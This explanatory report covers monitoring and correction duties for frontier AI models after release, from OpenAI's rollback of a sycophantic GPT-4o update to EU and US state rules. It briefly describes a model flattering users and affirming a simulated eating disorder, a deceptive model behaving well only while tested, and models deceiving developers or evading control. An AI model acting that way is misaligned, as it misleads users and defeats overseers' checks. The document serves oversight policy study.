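# Monitoring and updating requirements for frontier AI models after release

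## Why released models need watching, and the first proposals and promises, 2023 to 2024

Post-deployment monitoring of AI means gathering information on how a model behaves, how people use it and what harm it causes once it is in use. EU law calls it "post-market monitoring". Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed, and in some places enacted, rules that require it for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These rules usually also require the company to report serious incidents and to revise its risk assessment and safeguards when circumstances change. Their premise is that tests before release miss some risks, and that a model and its surroundings keep changing afterwards.

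### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

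OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

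The automated tests before release had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the trial users' approval. That approval was a weak check for sycophancy, since users tend to rate a sycophantic model well.

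The public found the problem within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a case Bloomberg reported in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated dizziness and hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model had to change. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

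OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the measured results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It would announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

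The rules repeatedly distinguish a model from a system. A model, such as GPT-4o, is the trained network. A system, such as ChatGPT, is the product around it, with its tools, filters and interface. In this repair, OpenAI changed only the system on Sunday night, then replaced the model on Monday. The law also distinguishes developers from deployers. A developer (a "provider" in EU terms) is the company that trains and releases a model. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, that uses an AI system in its own work. A developer's own testing or use of a model is internal use, whether or not the public also has access to the model.

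### What can change after release

The most obvious way for a released model to change is through further training, as GPT-4o did. A model can also become more capable or more dangerous without retraining, when people connect it to new tools, let it work for longer, put it to new uses, or find ways around its safeguards. Sometimes outsiders only discover something that was true of the model all along.

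*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Autonomous agents, which run the model in a loop, had been using up their allowance several minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists later discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country, although the model has not changed since the company tested it. In another scenario, a rival's model leaks, and people use it to devise attacks on a product whose filters had held for six months. The paper adds that some harms take time to develop, and that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

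*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate how much capability such changes can add. It reviewed techniques that developers and users apply after a model's initial training, and compared them using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is an estimate of the computation that would have produced a model as good as the improved one without the technique.

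Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters whose makers trained it a little further to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so they judged the improvement equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the techniques they surveyed gave an improvement equivalent to increasing training computation more than 5 times.

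These figures were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, and a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The inventors of a technique also have some reason to report the benchmarks on which it does best. But later work using the same unit suggests gains of a similar order. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimated that training models to reason before they answer was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training computation on three science and mathematics benchmarks.

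More recent measurements isolate the effect of how much work a model may do on a task before the tester stops it, a limit that can be raised without any further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in 2026, estimates how long a cybersecurity task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it four times out of five. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. No model that AISI tested could finish a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens.

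*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Newer models usually gained more from large inference budgets than older ones, so a fixed budget may understate each new generation's abilities by a wider margin. The effect varies by subject. On a benchmark of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In the cybersecurity tests, the models were told when they had succeeded, which doesn't happen in much other work.

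The software around a model also affects how well it performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the organisers' standard software, and 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software fitted to OpenAI's models. The fitted software also cost less to run.

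This is partly an argument for better tests before release. AISI now tests models at several budgets, and Davidson and colleagues had already urged developers to evaluate a model with the best enhancements available. But testers cannot try tools that do not exist yet, and AISI points out that budgets that are too expensive today will become affordable as the price of tokens falls. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, meaning that a developer would apply its safeguards well before a model reached the level of capability that worried it. They thought the buffer could be smaller if the developer monitored how the model's dangerous capabilities developed in use and responded. On this view, a company that does not monitor its released models should keep a larger buffer.

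### Correcting a model already in use

Watching a model is of little use without a plan for what to do next. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapted their plan from cybersecurity, where organisations have long prepared for break-ins they expect to happen eventually. It sets out a range of responses that a developer can combine.

| Response | What the developer can do |
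|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people or groups who misuse the model, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers from training it further |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools |
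| Shut down | Withdraw the model, power off its hardware, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review |

In the preparation stage, before anything has gone wrong, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and decides what evidence will trigger a response. For biological weapons, the trigger might be proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The response might be an emergency meeting, after which customers with safety-critical uses keep the model and everyone else goes back to the previous generation. The developer also records who may make which decisions, and agrees with important customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable.

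Monitoring draws on repeated tests of the released model, automated checks of inputs and outputs, reports from outside researchers and users, and the news. Staff separate real incidents from false alarms and escalate the serious ones. The threshold for raising an alarm is hard to set. If it is too low, people learn to ignore alarms or the company withdraws a model needlessly, and if it is too high, they miss real incidents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

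Once staff confirm a serious incident, the execution stage begins. The developer alerts the authorities and other companies that may have the same problem, judges the severity, and contains the damage, perhaps by closing a single account. Then it looks for the root cause and fixes it, which may mean retraining the model. In the recovery stage, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring service. It also tells customers what happened and investigates why it had not foreseen the incident in its earlier risk assessment. If a model has shown it can cause a catastrophic failure, O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to set an extremely high bar for restoring service, and in some cases not to restore it.

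Much depends on who has the authority to act. Some responses have to be automatic, because by the time a person reviewed a pathogen design, the user would already have it. For the rest, O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. In one of their scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests during the night, and the head of the security team shuts it down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the response plan allows it. OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update roughly followed the course they describe, from quick containment to a full rollback and a published review. Its preparation fell short, however, because its release process had no test for sycophancy and the company relied on early use and complaints to detect the problem.

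### Who holds the information

A developer sees only part of what happens to its model. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes what each party in the supply chain knows. Hosts, meaning cloud companies and developers that make models available, know which businesses have built a model into their products. The providers of those applications hold records of what people ask, flagged misuse, and how well the guardrails work. Harm shows up further along, among the people and organisations that use the application and others it affects, such as a job applicant whose CV an AI system has rejected. That applicant may not know AI was involved.

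Very little of this information is shared. Stein and Dunlop found that hosts were reluctant to disclose who their customers were, for competitive and privacy reasons, and that companies reported incidents only through voluntary schemes. They want governments to require incident reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. Experience in other sectors partly supports this. They note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

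Privacy limits how far monitoring can go. Stein and Dunlop warn that a government that scanned citizens' conversations with chatbots would restrict political freedom. They mention arguments for monitoring use only at companies that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. A duty limited to those companies would miss a case like GPT-4o, where the harm arose in ordinary users' private conversations with a chatbot.

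Another 2024 proposal, the "dynamic safety case", covers how a developer uses the information it has. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Developers would normally write one before release. In a dynamic safety case, they connect the argument's claims to indicators that they measure while the system runs. For example, the argument might assume that filters stop nearly all requests for help with malware. If live data show more of them getting through, that part of the argument no longer holds, and the developer has to fix either the filters or the case for keeping the model in use. The scheme depends on the choice of indicators, because live data can be misleading, as OpenAI's trial figures for GPT-4o were.

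### Dependence and downloadable weights

All of these proposals assume that withdrawing a model is a practical option for its developer. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days, but as O'Brien and colleagues observe, few people relied on either. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products breaks those products, which in some industries could lead to deaths. The developer also loses revenue and reputation, and its customers may move to a less careful competitor.

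O'Brien and colleagues reply that a developer rarely has to choose between full service and none. It can restrict one feature or one group of users, keep the model running for emergency services, and write into its contracts its right to intervene and the customer's duty to maintain a backup. These measures reduce the disruption but don't eliminate it. Customers may neglect their backups, and even a modest restriction on the length of text a model accepts will break applications that rely on long inputs. Good contracts also don't stop a rival from continuing to sell its own model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest regulation, financial incentives or a mutual insurance pool for companies that have to withdraw a model. The objection is therefore a reason to apply the duty to every developer at once.

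Downloadable weights pose a harder problem. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies and sees little of what people do with them. O'Brien and colleagues say their framework does not cover such models because its restrictions are largely unenforceable for them. A developer faces the same problem if someone steals a closed model's weights.

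Their partial answer relies on cloud providers, whose data centres host most large-scale use of AI, including that of open models. These providers could check the identity of customers who rent, for example, more than 1,000 chips for three months, take calls from law enforcement, and switch off a harmful service. This would reach large operations but not someone who runs a smaller model on their own machines. For open models, the assessment before release therefore matters most, since the developer cannot undo the release. Afterwards, the developer can still follow outside research and incident reports, warn users, and take what it learns into account before releasing the next version.

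### The Seoul commitments

Companies made their first broad international promises on these matters at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

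In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models across their whole life cycle. It agrees to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, monitor how close its models come to them, and explain in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. It also agrees to check whether its safeguards remain adequate, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Each company promises to publish all this in a safety framework, a standing document on how it assesses risks, which levels it accepts and which safeguards apply at each level.

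The commitments leave nearly every practical decision after release to the company, which picks its own thresholds and decides how often to retest a model. They set no deadline for acting on a discovery and don't require companies to report incidents to a government. They are voluntary and carry no penalty.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the resulting policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, compared with twenty signatories. All twelve policies include some provision for updating the policy itself. Nine cover when and how often the company will evaluate its models, typically during training, before deployment and after it; those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. Nine also give conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. These counts are based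 on written policies, which may differ from what companies do. They are also becoming outdated, since the comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

Incident response is not among the nine elements METR compares. Its summary therefore does not count the companies that have the kind of plan O'Brien and colleagues described in 2023, with named triggers, people authorised to act on them and a fallback for customers.

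## The European Union's rules, 2024 to 2025

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, turned several promises that companies had made in Seoul into legal duties. It has two sets of rules for monitoring AI after release, which people often confuse because both require reports of "serious incidents". Articles 72 and 73 cover AI systems with sensitive uses, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models for all uses.

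### High-risk systems

Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where they happened.

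Springlex (2024), an online copy of the Act, gives the legal definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

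The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the text from a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the deadlines. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

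Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core high-risk rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk. The European Union delayed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

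The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, so formally they have applied since August 2026, though they have little to apply to yet. A high-risk system already on the market when the core rules start is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The first compulsory reports will therefore probably come after December 2027.

Guidance is also late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to explain how to report serious incidents under Article 73. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Companies could comment until 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. For the monitoring plans under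 Article 72, the Omnibus replaced a compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and track serious incidents. It must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

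The Omnibus did not change these dates. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them in the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

Both sets of duties can apply to one product. If a frontier developer builds a recruitment tool on its own model, Article 55 governs the model, and Articles 72 and 73 will govern the tool. Under the Omnibus, the developer would report incidents with the tool to the AI Office instead of a national regulator, because it made both the model and the tool. A different company that built the tool on the same model would report to the national regulator.

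### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice specifies how often a developer must reassess a model and how many days "undue delay" allows, both of which Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk.

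Under the chapter, a signatory adopts a safety framework before release and writes a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. After release, the signatory monitors the model for signs that the explanation has failed. Whenever it has, the signatory reassesses the risks, updates the report and decides whether the model can stay in use. This process is close to the dynamic safety case, except that the Code does not require the signatory to tie each claim to a live measurement.

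#### Monitoring and outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), its affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) and its effects. The chapter lists eleven methods as examples, which signatories must take into account but need not all use. Several rely on reports from people, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels or bug bounties (payments for finding faults). Others involve searching for evidence, for instance in software repositories, known malware, social media, or logs of inputs and outputs kept in a form that protects privacy. The developer can also monitor model reasoning that is hidden from outsiders.

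A signatory that runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model in that product. For products that other companies build on the model, the signatory depends more on public sources and on what those companies share. It must tell the companies and their users about reporting channels, but the Code gives it no right to the companies' records. The Code therefore reduces the information gap that Stein and Dunlop described but does not eliminate it.

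Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought where these exist, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need this last version because safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it is able to do. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

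The Code protects these evaluators from legal or technical retaliation if they avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering the public or using their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. This puts them in a stronger position than outside researchers who depend on a company's goodwill, although the company still chooses the evaluators and judges how many are enough.

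#### Updates, reviews and recalls

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The examples cover most of the ways in which a released model can become more dangerous:

- a condition that the company named in the report has come about
- the model has changed, for example through further training, new tools or more computation when it answers
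- people use it differently or build it into new systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved it or a similar model
- better tests, or other developments, suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong

For most of these, the company has "a reasonable amount of time", but if a deliberate change triggers an update, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market.

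A company must also send the AI Office a new report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It may skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one for every risk.

Measure 7.7 requires a company to give the AI Office the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and any update within five business days of it being "confirmed", which means approved under the company's own procedures. Only national security laws can justify redactions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons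 for going ahead and any changes in the wider risk landscape.

Measure 1.3 requires a separate review of the safety framework. At least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if there are grounds for doubt, the company must check whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework still suits its models and how it expects to develop and use them over the next year. The review must list any lapses and the reasons for them, and the company must plan how to prevent more. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days of approving it.

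Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must act before proceeding. As necessary, it can withhold the model, restrict its licence or uses, withdraw it or recall it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Seoul commitments contained a similar promise, but signatories of the Code must explain their decision to a regulator.

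#### Reporting incidents

The Code's deadlines for a first incident report mostly match those of Article 73, with one addition.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Systemic-risk models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
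| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, these periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the response. The developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. Developers must keep their records for at least five years. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models, separate from the one for high-risk systems (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

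The duty to track incidents applies throughout the model's life, so it can cover a breach during internal use. Post-market monitoring starts only when the model goes on the market.

### An example with dates

A hypothetical developer has signed the Code and releases its most capable model on 11 January 2027. In March it gives the model a web browser and the ability to run programs, which it judges to be a material change. On 20 April, attackers begin using the model to break into a retailer's network. The retailer notices on 28 April, and the developer learns of its model's involvement on 5 May.

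| Date | Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The model goes on the market | The AI Office has access to the Model Report |
| 12 March | The developer approves an updated Model Report | It must give the AI Office access by 19 March |
| 15 March | The new tools go live | The full risk assessment and updated report must already be complete |
| 5 May | The developer learns that its model was involved in the breach | A first incident report by 10 May, and a new look at the Model Report |
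| 10 May | The developer files the first incident report | An intermediate report by 7 June if the incident is unresolved |
| 18 June | The developer resolves the incident | A final incident report by 17 August |
| 11 January 2028 | A year has passed since release | The yearly framework review is due, if the breach has not forced an earlier one |

In March, the company can release the tools four days before the new assessment is due at the AI Office. The company must assess the change before release under the Code, but it does not need the AI Office's approval.

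The breach in May requires the developer to file an incident report by a fixed deadline. If the breach materially undermines the case for accepting the risks, the developer must also update the Model Report within a reasonable time. It may have to switch the tools off under Measure 4.2 while it adds safeguards. If the attack had instead seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the first incident report would have been due on 7 May.

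The attack had been going on for 15 days before the reporting period began. A developer that monitors its model poorly may learn of an incident later, which also pushes back its reporting deadline. Only the general duty to monitor counteracts this delay.

### How much the companies decide

The Code is therefore much more precise about what a duty requires than about when it begins. For example, the GPT-4o update, which predated the Code, was the kind of deliberate change that Measure 7.6 covers, but OpenAI expected its effect to be subtle. A company that sincerely expects a subtle effect could conclude that nothing material has changed and release the update without a new assessment. The chapter's glossary does not define "materially". It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives the AI Office a standard to argue from but no fixed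 test.

Some of this flexibility is justified, because new kinds of tools and tests appear every few months, and a fixed list of changes would soon miss important ones while forcing companies to reassess trivial ones. The Code also directs readers to interpret its terms in light of its purpose. But flexible terms need a regulator that can check how companies apply them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament. They object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

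The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models sensibly spares companies from repeating the whole procedure for a model that adds no new risk. To use it, a company compares the model with a "safe reference model". The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no other known difference that would materially raise it. The company then does not have to make six-monthly updates, provide outside evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report for that model.

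The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model released before the Code appeared can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison also relies on lightweight benchmarks, although results can depend heavily on the software and computation that testers allow. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the comparison. If a reference model no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

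### Who signed, and what binds the rest

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Zhipu.ai, which had both joined the Seoul commitments, are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

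That objection has some basis, since Article 55 contains no five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches and no right of free access for outside evaluators. But its wording is so general that any usable guide would have to add detail. A company can use other methods, though Article 55 still binds it. It must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance" and work out for itself how quickly to report an incident.

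The Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but signing does not create a presumption that they comply with the Act. Only harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Code is also not law, so a signatory that files a report on the eighth day instead of the fifth has broken its commitment, but the Commission would still have to establish that it broke the Act.

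Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine any developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company, and it takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. It can also question companies before any fine, as it has since done with OpenAI and Anthropic.

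In a statement published with the text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter said they had written it for only about 5 to 15 developers. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations covered a handful of models when the law passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computation, and let developers contest the presumption quickly. Otherwise, they warned, the AI Office would have to spread its attention over many models no longer near the frontier.

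They also thought the AI Office was too small. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster recruitment, on the model of the UK's AISI. They said nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, because its staff were always working towards urgent deadlines. The Omnibus of July 2026 requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but sets no number. It also gives the Office more work by making it supervise many AI systems that developers build on their own models.

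## American state laws and federal guidance, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Three states have passed laws for frontier developers, with largely the same wording. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the developer's later training, so a model can become a frontier model after release. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

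The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's original text with text close to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

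Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Its rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

### Duties after release

A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's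 limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, the first such requirement in any state according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In the engrossed version of the bill, which preceded final passage, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, but does not have to test the model. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

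All three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, which companies already publish with most major models.

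This duty applies only when a developer changes the model. The hypothetical company in O'Brien and colleagues' paper, which raised a limit on prompts, would probably not have to publish anything. Nor would a company that learns from new tests that an unchanged model is more dangerous than it had thought, although the EU's Code can require an updated Model Report after such a discovery. The state laws also contain no general duty to monitor a released model, so a large developer has to do only the monitoring that its own framework commits it to.

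Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California the company sets the alternative schedule, while in New York the state office has to agree to it. The laws do not set a minimum standard for the assessments. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn that such reporting duties can reward a company for assessing less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they also criticise limits on sharing the results. California's SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention internal-use summaries, whereas New York's law covers both.

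### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
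| First yearly summary for lawmakers | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The wording in New York and Illinois also makes it harder to delay, because the 72-hour period can start once the company knows the relevant facts, even if it has not yet reached a formal conclusion.

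The reports are short. California's form has four items: the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer may amend its report later but does not have to. None of the laws requires the root cause analysis that signatories of the EU's Code must file. New York's office can make rules requiring more information after an incident, which could close part of this gap.

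The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the yearly summaries contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report does not face these fines.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws share a definition with four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
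- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

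The first three categories therefore require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the state laws until someone was hurt. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have five days to report it. The state laws also do not cover a single death after a chatbot encouraged a user to stop eating, unless the case also involved stolen weights, loss of control or deception of the developer. Under the Code, developers have ten days to report a death.

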